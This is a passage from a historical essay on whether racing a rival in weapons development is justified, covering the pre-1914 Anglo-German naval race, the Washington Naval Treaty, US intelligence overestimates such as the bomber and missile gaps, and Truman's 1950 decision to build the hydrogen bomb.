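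McKenna had been a critic of naval spending when he arrived at the Admiralty in 1908, but he now asked for six ships and then for eight. The Sea Lords, the admirals who advised him, signalled that they would resign together if the government ignored their warnings. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, and Winston Churchill, then a junior member of the Cabinet, thought four would be enough, but crowds chanted "We want eight and we won't wait." In March the government asked for four ships and the power to order four more if Germany's shipbuilding required it. It eventually ordered all eight.

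When McKenna confirmed the second four ships in July, he based much of his case on new programmes of four ships each in Italy and Austria-Hungary. In February 1911 the MP Robert Harcourt recalled that the government had justified the extra ships only by the possibility of 17 German dreadnoughts, and asked McKenna why Britain had gone ahead anyway (Hansard, 1911). McKenna said the answer was too long for question time.

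By Harcourt's figures, Britain would have 20 dreadnoughts in 1912 with the four extra ships and 16 without them. Sixteen was a comfortable lead over the ten that Germany actually had, but it would have been one too few if Germany had had 17. Germany was certainly building, so the first premise of the racing argument was true, but the Admiralty justified the second four ships by how fast it thought Germany was building, and it was wrong about that.

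### Haldane's mission and Churchill's holiday

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. Britain wanted Germany to drop or slow Tirpitz's new navy bill. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have left France to face Germany without British help. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and most of its diplomats would have traded ships for better relations. But Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any deal that cut his fleet. The bill became law in June and added three battleships.

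Churchill, who had taken over the Admiralty in October 1911, tried a different method that needed no negotiation. In March 1912 he told the Commons that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme. He then offered a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start any battleships. If Germany dropped its three ships for 1913, Britain would drop five. He repeated the offer twice in 1913, the second time estimating that a year's holiday would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

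Kaiser Wilhelm II replied politely that such a holiday would be possible only between allies, and privately called Churchill's speech arrogant. German leaders had several reasons to refuse:

- A holiday would keep Britain ahead, and Germany wanted a political agreement before it accepted any limit.
- Tirpitz feared that it would encourage opponents of his programme in the Reichstag.
- Shipyards might have to dismiss workers.
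- Britain's offer did not cover all its ships. The Spectator (1913) reported a British programme of 25 ships to Germany's 14 over six years, but ships from Malaya and Canada, and any that Britain needed for the Mediterranean, would come on top.

Many people in London opposed the holiday too. Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office thought any negotiation with "so unscrupulous an adversary" dangerous, and King George V agreed with the Kaiser that Churchill should drop the subject. Britain never made a formal proposal. Hansard records Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, confirming that Britain had raised the idea only in public speeches. Tirpitz used the lack of a formal proposal as an excuse. British MPs read reports that he would examine any such proposal with goodwill, but Maurer (2014), a historian of naval strategy, writes that Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that Berlin would reject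 one.

Historians disagree about whether Churchill was sincere in proposing a naval holiday. Bönker dismisses the talk of naval holidays as propaganda, whereas Maurer considers the offers a serious attempt to end the race. In May 1914 Churchill hoped to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta and drew up an agenda that included the holiday, limits on the size of ships, and mutual inspections to reduce spying. Grey and the prime minister stopped the trip, but the detailed agenda suggests that the proposal was more than propaganda. Churchill also wrote that he did not expect agreement on the holiday, and he hoped a German refusal would help him defend naval spending to his own party. He probably wanted the holiday but saw that a refusal would also be useful to him.

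Britain and Germany failed to reach a deal because they disagreed about what ratio of ships was fair and what Germany should receive in return for accepting it. Verification was not the obstacle, since both governments could see roughly how many battleships the other was building, and Churchill was willing to allow inspections.

### Why the race slackened

The race slackened from 1912 without a treaty. Germany's 1908 law had provided for four ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Tirpitz wanted three a year, but the 1912 law gave him only three extra battleships, spread over several years. In March 1913, an MP quoted Tirpitz as accepting Churchill's view of the two fleets' relative strength, which allowed Britain about 16 dreadnoughts for every ten German ones (Hansard, 1913).

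The race ended partly because dreadnoughts were expensive and German governments found it hard to raise new taxes. Britain had shown in Lloyd George's "People's Budget" of 1909 that it would raise taxes, even if that caused a constitutional crisis. A growing number of Germans also argued that the country should spend on its army instead, since the naval race had helped push Britain towards France and Russia. By the spring of 1914 even Tirpitz thought that more battleships would be counterproductive, because Churchill would outbuild Germany, though the Kaiser still wanted more.

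Britain's lead made these arguments hard to answer. When war broke out, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58% of the British total, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had aimed for. Bönker judges that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began.

Although the naval race slackened, Germany never built less than its legal programme required. In that sense Churchill was right when he told the Commons in February 1914 that German building had not been reduced (Hansard (1914)). Meanwhile, Germany passed large army laws in 1912 and 1913, and the combined military spending of the two alliances, which Richardson used to test his equations, was rising faster than ever.

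The case gives the racing argument mixed support. Britain faced a rival that would not stop, and it stayed safe at sea by outbuilding that rival. But Tirpitz's plan made Britain more hostile to Germany, and the German fleet was still too small to force concessions.

### Do arms races cause wars?

The First World War followed this race so closely that many people assumed the race had caused it. If arms races do cause wars, then when both sides build, they add a danger beyond that of the weapons themselves, and the third premise of the racing argument is harder to satisfy.

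Political scientists have tested this by comparing many disputes. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each one, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand, smoothed the figures, and multiplied the two growth rates. A high product was meant to show that both sides had been arming quickly.

| Disputes in Wallace's study | Total | Ended in war | Share |
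|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Without an arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |

The difference is very large, which is one reason other researchers examined his method so closely. One weakness is that he multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so 20% on one side and 5% on the other give the same product as 10% on each, though only the second looks like an even race. Wallace also split large wars into pairs of countries, so each world war could be counted many times.

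Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) examined major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, after changing the coding of the disputes and the index. It found no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides ended in war, and almost 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them.

Sample (1997) then repeated the test in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, using measures devised by Diehl and another researcher, Horn, and different sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years.

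Sample's result makes it hard to argue that arms races and wars are unrelated, but it doesn't show that the races cause the wars. Two governments that expect to fight each other will usually arm first, in which case the race is a symptom of their hostility. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample by asking for tests that could separate a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one.

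The naval race before 1914 seems to have contributed to the war indirectly. It had slackened by 1912, and Bönker says it did not cause the decision for war in 1914. But he argues that it created distrust, and that losing it made German leaders fear for their country's place as a world power, which made them more willing to take risks.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the war, Britain, the United States and Japan began competing to build even larger ships. The United States was building a fleet meant to equal Britain's, and Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by opening with a list of ships to scrap. He proposed that the three countries give up 66 large warships, built or under construction, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons.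 Thirty would be American, 19 British and 17 Japanese.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 changed some details but kept the plan. It fixed the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, in these ratios:

| United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The parties agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. After that they could replace ships that were at least 20 years old, but no replacement could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States had already launched the 32,600-ton battleship Washington when it signed, and its navy sank the unfinished hull as a target in 1924. Japan cancelled four planned battleships with 18-inch guns.

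This holiday was meant to last ten years, compared with one year for Churchill's. Unlike Germany in 1912, Japan got something for accepting a smaller fleet. Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it much harder for them to attack Japan. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for the lower ratio if pressed. All three governments were also tired of paying for ships.

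The treaty had no inspectors, unlike some later nuclear treaties, but it hardly needed them to count battleships. A capital ship took about three years to build, only a few yards could build one, and it spent months on an open slip before launching. Dawson had found one at Danzig by walking across some ice. Each navy had only a few dozen capital ships, so an extra one would stand out, and a government that hid one would gain little. The error of 1909 was about how quickly ships would be finished, which mattered much less under a ban on starting them.

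The size of ships was harder to check than their number. Japan and Italy both built cruisers, a smaller class of warship, that were heavier than the treaty allowed.

Competition also moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, so the navies built many that reached both limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the size of cruiser fleets. France and Italy stayed away, and Britain, which wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, could not agree with the United States, which wanted fewer and larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited British, American and Japanese cruisers and extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

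The treaty system collapsed because Japan no longer wanted it. Japan's navy had long been divided. Some officers supported the treaties because they thought Japan could not outbuild the United States, while others thought a fleet at 60% of American strength would lose a war. The second group won control after the London treaty and Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The limits on fleet size expired at the end of 1936.

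The Washington treaty is strong evidence that agreement is possible. For about fourteen years it held back battleship building among countries that had just been racing, and it limited the same basic type of ship that Britain and Germany had failed to limit in 1912. It also shows why a government might hesitate to rely on such an agreement, since Japan could leave legally with two years' notice. In November 1937 Japan laid down the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, and its builders hid the dock behind screens of rope matting. American intelligence knew that Japan was building new battleships but badly underestimated the size of their guns.

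## How often was the rival really racing?

In 1909 the British Admiralty knew that Germany was building battleships but misjudged how fast. Between 1939 and 1961 American officials and scientists made larger errors of the same kind about atomic bombs, bombers and missiles. They overestimated the rival in three of four cases and underestimated it in the other.

| Case | American estimate | What was true | When Washington could have known |
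|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Possible by 1943 | A laboratory project that never grew into an attempt to build a bomb | End of 1943 |
| Soviet heavy bombers | 400–600 by 1960 | About 200 at most | 1956 to 1958 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | 500 by 1962 | At most about 25 launchers in September 1961 | 1961 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in 1953 | Tested on 29 August 1949 | Only after the test |

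*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that two huge American projects, the atomic bomb and then intercontinental missiles, rested on mistakes about what the rival was doing. These cases show how such errors arise and how long they last, but not how often governments make them, because the cases are famous for how large the errors were.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilárd had helped write. It warned that uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and that one of them, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). As signs of German interest, Einstein (1939) noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin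 institute that was repeating American research on uranium.

This evidence was thin, but it suggested the right conclusion. German scientists had met in April 1939 to discuss nuclear energy, and the army set up its own uranium project soon after the war began. According to the historian Mark Walker's *Nazis and the Bomb*, the younger von Weizsäcker worked out in 1940 that a reactor would produce a new explosive element, now called plutonium.

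Until late 1941 Germany was winning the war without new weapons. Then the Soviet army counterattacked, the United States entered the war, and the German army's weapons office asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect a nuclear weapon. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take great resources and could not be built soon. The office decided to keep the work at laboratory scale and handed it to a civilian research council. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, won further support in 1942 partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing, as Walker recounts elsewhere. Germans were therefore making a mild version of the racing argument too, and its first premise, that the rival was doing the same work, was true.

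Historians disagree about how far the Germans had got. Walker considers the two countries' projects comparable until the summer of 1942. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, objects that British and American scientists already understood far more about how a bomb would work. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, go further, saying a German bomb programme never started. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, had worked out the basic physics of a uranium bomb in a few days in 1940, and nobody in Germany produced anything equivalent. Popp and his co-authors think Germany might just have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a crash programme by about mid-1940. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on the uranium project, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

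American fear peaked just as the Germans were scaling back. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Alex Wellerstein notes on his *Nuclear Secrecy Blog* that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German project and assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and had started earlier. Many others feared that Germany was as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

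Reassuring evidence began to arrive early. Peierls and another refugee physicist, Klaus Fuchs, read German scientific journals for the British. They reported little cause for alarm in August 1942, the month in which the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, formally began. British intelligence also had a spy at a German scientific publisher and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was making no real progress.

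General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he refused to treat this conclusion as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough uranium. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy", and by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

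Proof came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe. According to HistoryNet, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers at Strasbourg in November 1944 that included correspondence with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have had some doubt until the Allies seized the remaining materials and scientists in spring 1945.

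The end of 1943 is the fairest estimate of when Washington could have known that Germany was not really racing. It could not yet have been certain, but it had a well-informed ally's judgement and its own experience of what a bomb required. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and by the end of the war its uranium plants used nearly 1% of American electricity. Germany would have struggled to hide a project of that size or protect it from bombing.

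### The bomber gap

In 1955 Soviet pilots flew about ten new Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand at a Moscow air display, then flew them past again in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that observers thought they had seen at least 20, which implied a force of up to 40. American analysts soon believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers.

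In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son, a White House aide, compared two years of forecasts of the number of Soviet heavy bombers, including tankers that refuel other aircraft in flight.

| Year | Forecast in 1957 | Forecast in 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 150–250 | 100–125 |
| 1959 | 250–450 | 100–150 |
| 1960 | 400–600 | 100–200 |
| 1961 | 400–600 | 150–250 |
| 1962 | 400–600 | 200–300 |

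The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of its other heavy bomber, the Bear, in long-range service. A 1954 forecast, made before the display, had expected about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. The Bison was the only Soviet heavy jet bomber in those years, so this forecast was much closer than the ones that used the new evidence.

The first good check came in the summer of 1956, when American U-2 spy planes made five flights over the Soviet Union. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that there were almost 100 Bison bombers. But the forecasts stayed high for more than a year. One flight had photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad, which analysts could interpret as a small part of a large force or most of a small one. Belfield puts the 1956 total at 30, which would mean that the flight photographed the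 whole force. He also reports that the United States had built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers by 1957.

### The missile gap

By 1958 analysts thought the Soviet Union was giving up a rapid bomber build-up, and they worried about missiles instead. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising the White House, warned that the United States was falling behind. The official 1958 estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly in 1961.

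The danger was a surprise attack on American bombers still on the ground. In 1960 a *National Intelligence Estimate*, a joint judgement by American intelligence agencies, described three possible Soviet programmes. Under the fastest, Soviet planners could be confident by about mid-1961 of severely damaging most of the bombers' bases in a first salvo. Under the smallest, they could devastate the main American cities sometime that year.

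The estimates had begun to improve in late 1959. According to a CIA study of the episode (1975), they then gave a realistic date for the first Soviet deployment and put more weight on launchers than on missiles, since launchers limit how many missiles a country can fire at once. But the forecasts of numbers remained too high until September 1961, when new information, much of it from the first spy satellites, caused a "sharp downward revision" in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

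The number usually quoted from this period, four Soviet missiles, comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who had helped plan against a Soviet surprise attack as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute. He recalled an estimate of exactly four ICBMs at one site, compared with about forty American ones. The September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for only a few, and the high end allowed for sites that the Americans had not found. Even at the high end, the United States was ahead.

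But the Soviet Union was still building missiles. The same estimate strongly supported earlier figures for its medium-range missiles, which threatened America's allies in Europe. According to the Office of the Historian, which publishes American diplomatic records, American intelligence had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes by October 1963, all begun before December 1961, and estimated that 105 to 120 launchers were working. The Americans had been right that the Soviet Union meant to have many more missiles, even though they were wrong about how many it had in 1961.

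### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States made the opposite error with the Soviet atomic bomb, underestimating how soon it would come. Belfield cites an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build one. In July 1949 American intelligence still put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and Washington learned of it a few days later, when an aircraft picked up radioactive debris.

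Espionage explains part of the error. Fuchs, who had helped the British judge the German project, later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. He passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely followed that design. Belfield says that only "immense espionage" let the Soviet Union catch up within four years of the war. The historian David Holloway estimates that the spies saved only one to two years, and that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. If he is right, the Soviet bomb would have come sooner than the Americans estimated even if no secrets had leaked.

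This case shows the risk of relaxing because a rival seems far behind. If the United States had planned on having no atomic rival until 1953, it would have been wrong by four years. The error did less damage than it might have because the United States already had atomic bombs.

But the case also shows that a race can begin with a mistake and then become real. The Soviet Union had only a small atomic project during the war, and Stalin made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima. The American project, which began out of fear of Germany, gave him a reason to hurry and information that helped him build the bomb faster.

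### Why the estimates were wrong

Secrecy made it hard to tell whether the Soviet Union and Germany were really racing. The Soviet government hid its bases and factories and let foreigners see new weapons mainly at parades, where it controlled what they saw. In Germany, no amount of searching could prove there was nothing to find. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, examined a German paper whose publication suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

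Three of the four estimates were too high partly because analysts filled the gaps left by secrecy with assumptions, often that the rival would do what they would do in its place. Compton assumed this about German physicists. The bomber analysts expected the Soviet air force to develop bombers in much the same order as the American one had. In an estimate of March 1956, they admitted that their evidence was "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary", so they also relied on what they thought Soviet leaders would decide they needed. They reasoned that these leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and would therefore build many bombers. They also noted that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

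Worst-case planning pushed the numbers up further. The 1956 estimate was of "gross capabilities", meaning roughly the largest attack the Soviet Union could probably make, before any losses in combat. Such an estimate is useful for planning a defence, but it misleads people when someone later quotes it as a forecast of what the rival will build.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He presumably hoped to deter an attack and win concessions without paying for a large force. But the boast also helped Americans argue for building more missiles, and left him further behind.

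Some of those making the estimates also had budgets at stake. Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that advocates of air power had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, well before the Moscow display. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast 200. The missile gap was useful to politicians too, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, when the press was reporting hundreds of Soviet launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection by an American intelligence official.

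Self-interest is probably only part of the explanation. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet it forecast 400. Even the Army and Navy's figure was well above the 105 to 120 launchers that American intelligence later counted. There is also no sign that Compton invented his fear to get more money, although it did help his project.

### Was it a mistake to race?

Belfield calls the two American efforts "sprints", meaning projects that take up about 0.4% of national income in their peak year. He argues that they mainly brought forward dangerous weapons that the rival was not rushing to build. He thinks the atomic bomb might otherwise have come perhaps a decade later, and large ICBM forces about five years later. The bomb might then have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when Belfield thinks international control would have had a better chance.

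These dates are guesses, as Belfield partly acknowledges. The missile estimate looks generous, since the Soviet Union had begun its 18 complexes by the end of 1961. It may have begun some of them in response to the American build-up, but nobody knows how many. The atomic estimate depends on whether Congress would have paid for such a project in peacetime, and on how fast other countries would have moved without an American bomb to copy.

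The main reply is that the Manhattan Project was insurance. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and if Hitler had got one first, the Allies might have lost the war. Suppose that defeat by a German bomb would have done the Allies harm worth 50 times the project's cost, and that an official in 1942 saw a 20% chance of it. If an American bomb would have halved that risk by deterring Hitler, the project was worth five times its cost. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone reasoning this way could think a German bomb unlikely and still want to build an American one.

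Belfield and his critics mostly agree on this point. He calls the scientists "arguably right" to join, given what they knew at the time. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that repeats much of his case, says they were "surely right" in 1942.

The insurance argument weakens as the danger shrinks. If the official's 20% estimate had fallen to 1% by early 1944, the protection would have been worth only a quarter of the project's full cost. The government had spent much of the money by then, so finishing might still have been worthwhile, but it would have needed a new justification. A few scientists saw this, but only one left Los Alamos because of it.

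A country that builds a bomb as insurance against a rival should also pay to find out what the rival is doing, which costs far less than the bomb. The American record on this is harder to defend. Groves did not create a dedicated group to gather intelligence on enemy atomic work until late 1943, more than a year after the project began. Popp and his co-authors think the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, though the journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. The Allies did attack the German project directly, which was another form of insurance. Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers stopped a plant in Norway from producing heavy water, which the German reactors needed.

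Fear of Soviet missiles was reasonable in 1957 too, since the Soviet Union had just tested an ICBM and the United States had not yet tested one successfully. But building hundreds of American ICBMs was only one possible response. The immediate danger was to bombers on the ground, and the Air Force could reduce it by spreading them among more bases and keeping some ready to take off at once. These steps would have helped whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or 400, and they would have given the Americans time to get better photographs.

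Belfield's main advice is to make sure a rival is really racing before joining a race. He presents his two cases as warnings and doesn't claim that most races are mistaken. That distinction matters because someone who had learned to distrust every alarming estimate would have been even less prepared for the Soviet test of 1949. A government that checks on its rival has to be equally ready to find that the rival is ahead or that it isn't racing.

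## Could the hydrogen bomb have been left unbuilt?

Within weeks of the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, American officials were arguing about whether to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Their debate is the closest historical test of the racing argument, because the government's scientific advisers proposed in writing that the United States hold back, and President Truman overruled them.

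An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, in which light nuclei join together. The main fuel in the plans of 1949 was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium fuses only at temperatures like those inside a star, so scientists hoped to use a fission bomb to ignite it. They also expected to need some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. If the fuel can be made to burn, adding more deuterium makes the explosion larger. Deuterium is cheap, so the size of the bomb is limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry.

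### The advisers' report

Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. In a memorandum of 5 October 1949, he asked his colleagues for a "quantum jump", by which he meant an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The effort was to be on the scale of the wartime atomic project if necessary. In his 1982 history of the decision in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, calls this the first recorded recommendation of such an effort. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, also thought his memorandum had set off the debate. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the same thing, as was Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy.

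The Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They supported other work on nuclear weapons, and wanted the Commission to look into making more bomb material, develop atomic weapons for the battlefield, and test "boosting", which burns a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. But none of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build it, and all hoped that the world could avoid the weapon.

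They disagreed about the terms. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. In a brief reply to the racing argument, they conceded that the Soviet Union might well succeed, but said that an American programme would not deter it and that the United States could retaliate against a Super about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

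The claim about retaliation is more plausible than it sounds, because of how explosions scale. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore destroys about 100 times the area, and one with 100 times the energy destroys about 20 times the area, as the six said. A hundred atomic bombs, well spread out, could destroy as much as the largest Super they had in mind. The Super's main military advantage was that one aircraft carrying it could destroy as much as many aircraft carrying atomic bombs.

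Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wrote a separate opinion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their plan was less absolute than the majority's. Under it, the president would declare it wrong to start a programme to develop the weapon and would invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The committee explained in its joint report that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi thought that a pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon at an advanced stage of development and others could probably detect the test.

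So the majority mainly disputed the premise that coming second is worse than the danger of both countries building the bomb. Fermi and Rabi disputed it too, and questioned whether a verifiable agreement was impossible. Nobody on the committee denied that the Soviet Union might build the bomb.

### The replies

The Commission split three to two. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the members' views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). He and two colleagues, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, recommended against the Super "at this time". Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. The other two members were Gordon Dean and Strauss, the Super's first advocate on the Commission. They wanted to approach Moscow secretly first about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that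 failed or seemed unlikely to work soon. Dean thought that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, worry Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin.

All five agreed on a list of technical points, which did not all favour one side. They thought the Soviet Union could probably build a Super in about the time the United States would need, which was at least three years, so an American programme had to start immediately to be reasonably sure of keeping up. But they thought that by 1956 the Super might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by making more fission bombs. A ship could carry a bomb too big for any aircraft, which might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union. They believed American instruments would detect the first Soviet test.

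The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, gave Truman almost the full argument for racing. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, and that an American decision not to develop it "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". They asked for a clear determination to be second to none, but not for a crash programme.

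McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief and hinted at trouble in Congress if the president refused. According to the historian Patrick Coffey in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, McMahon also read the Commission's report aloud to the Joint Chiefs, commenting as he went. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, summarised the case that Teller, Strauss and their allies made. They argued that the Soviets would eventually succeed, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between developing the Super and developing any other weapon.

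Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and couldn't see why Stalin would follow an American example. This was a gap in their case, and Bundy writes that neither man ever gave a solid reason to think Stalin would. But their claim that the United States could safely come second did not depend on this, and Acheson seems to have given that claim less attention.

Gordon Arneson, Acheson's adviser on atomic energy, recalled in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990) that "there really wasn't any choice". If the United States didn't build the bomb, he said, the Russians certainly would, and so would the British and the French. His answer combines the racing argument with the forecast that someone will build it anyway. Only the forecast applies to Britain and France, because they were allies and a British hydrogen bomb would not have endangered the United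 States.

### The meeting of 31 January 1950

Truman had asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him together. Johnson bypassed the other two and sent the Joint Chiefs' paper straight to the president. By 19 January Truman had decided that the paper "made good sense".

Truman was also running out of time to decide in private. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had mentioned the bomb on television on 1 November, and by the middle of January leading journalists were writing about it. Truman wanted to act before a public debate forced him to. The Spectator (1950) wrote that without the senator's remark, Truman would probably not have made his announcement in that form or at that time.

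On 31 January the three advisers agreed on a two-page recommendation to go ahead and took it to the White House. Lilienthal had accepted the text, but when he began to explain his regrets, Truman cut him short. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

Accounts of what Truman said differ. In Arneson's version, which he probably heard from Acheson soon afterwards, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three men nodded, and he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." In this account, Truman concluded that the United States must build the bomb because the Soviet Union could, without asking how bad it would be to come second. Coffey, who cites no source, has Truman ask "What the hell are we waiting for?" and give no reason for going ahead.

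Coffey thinks Truman just needed to look tough after a run of bad news that included the Communist victory in China and the confession of the spy Klaus Fuchs. Bundy replies that Fuchs confessed only four days before the decision, too late to affect it. Truman had endorsed the Joint Chiefs' paper twelve days before the decision, so the racing argument probably did persuade him. Political pressure better explains why he decided so quickly and heard so few alternatives.

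That day Truman (1950) told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and he said publicly only that work would "continue". In February the council of the Federation of American Scientists warned that if Americans made hydrogen bombs the Russians would too, so nobody should expect a monopoly to provide security. In March Truman approved an all-out programme.

### The tests

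Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to build. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the solution early in 1951. Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, and Teller saw that the bomb's radiation, which travels at the speed of light, could do this. In their two-stage design, a fairly small fission explosion can ignite any amount of fusion fuel. Experts who met in Oppenheimer's office that June agreed that the idea was sound, and Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet".

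The main tests followed over the next four years. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

| Date | Test | Design | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | Two-stage, too bulky to be a weapon | 10 megatons |
| 16 November 1952 | King (US) | Fission only | About 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | First Soviet test using fusion | A large fission explosion burning a little fusion fuel | A few hundred kilotons |
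| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | Two-stage, small enough for an aircraft | 15 megatons |
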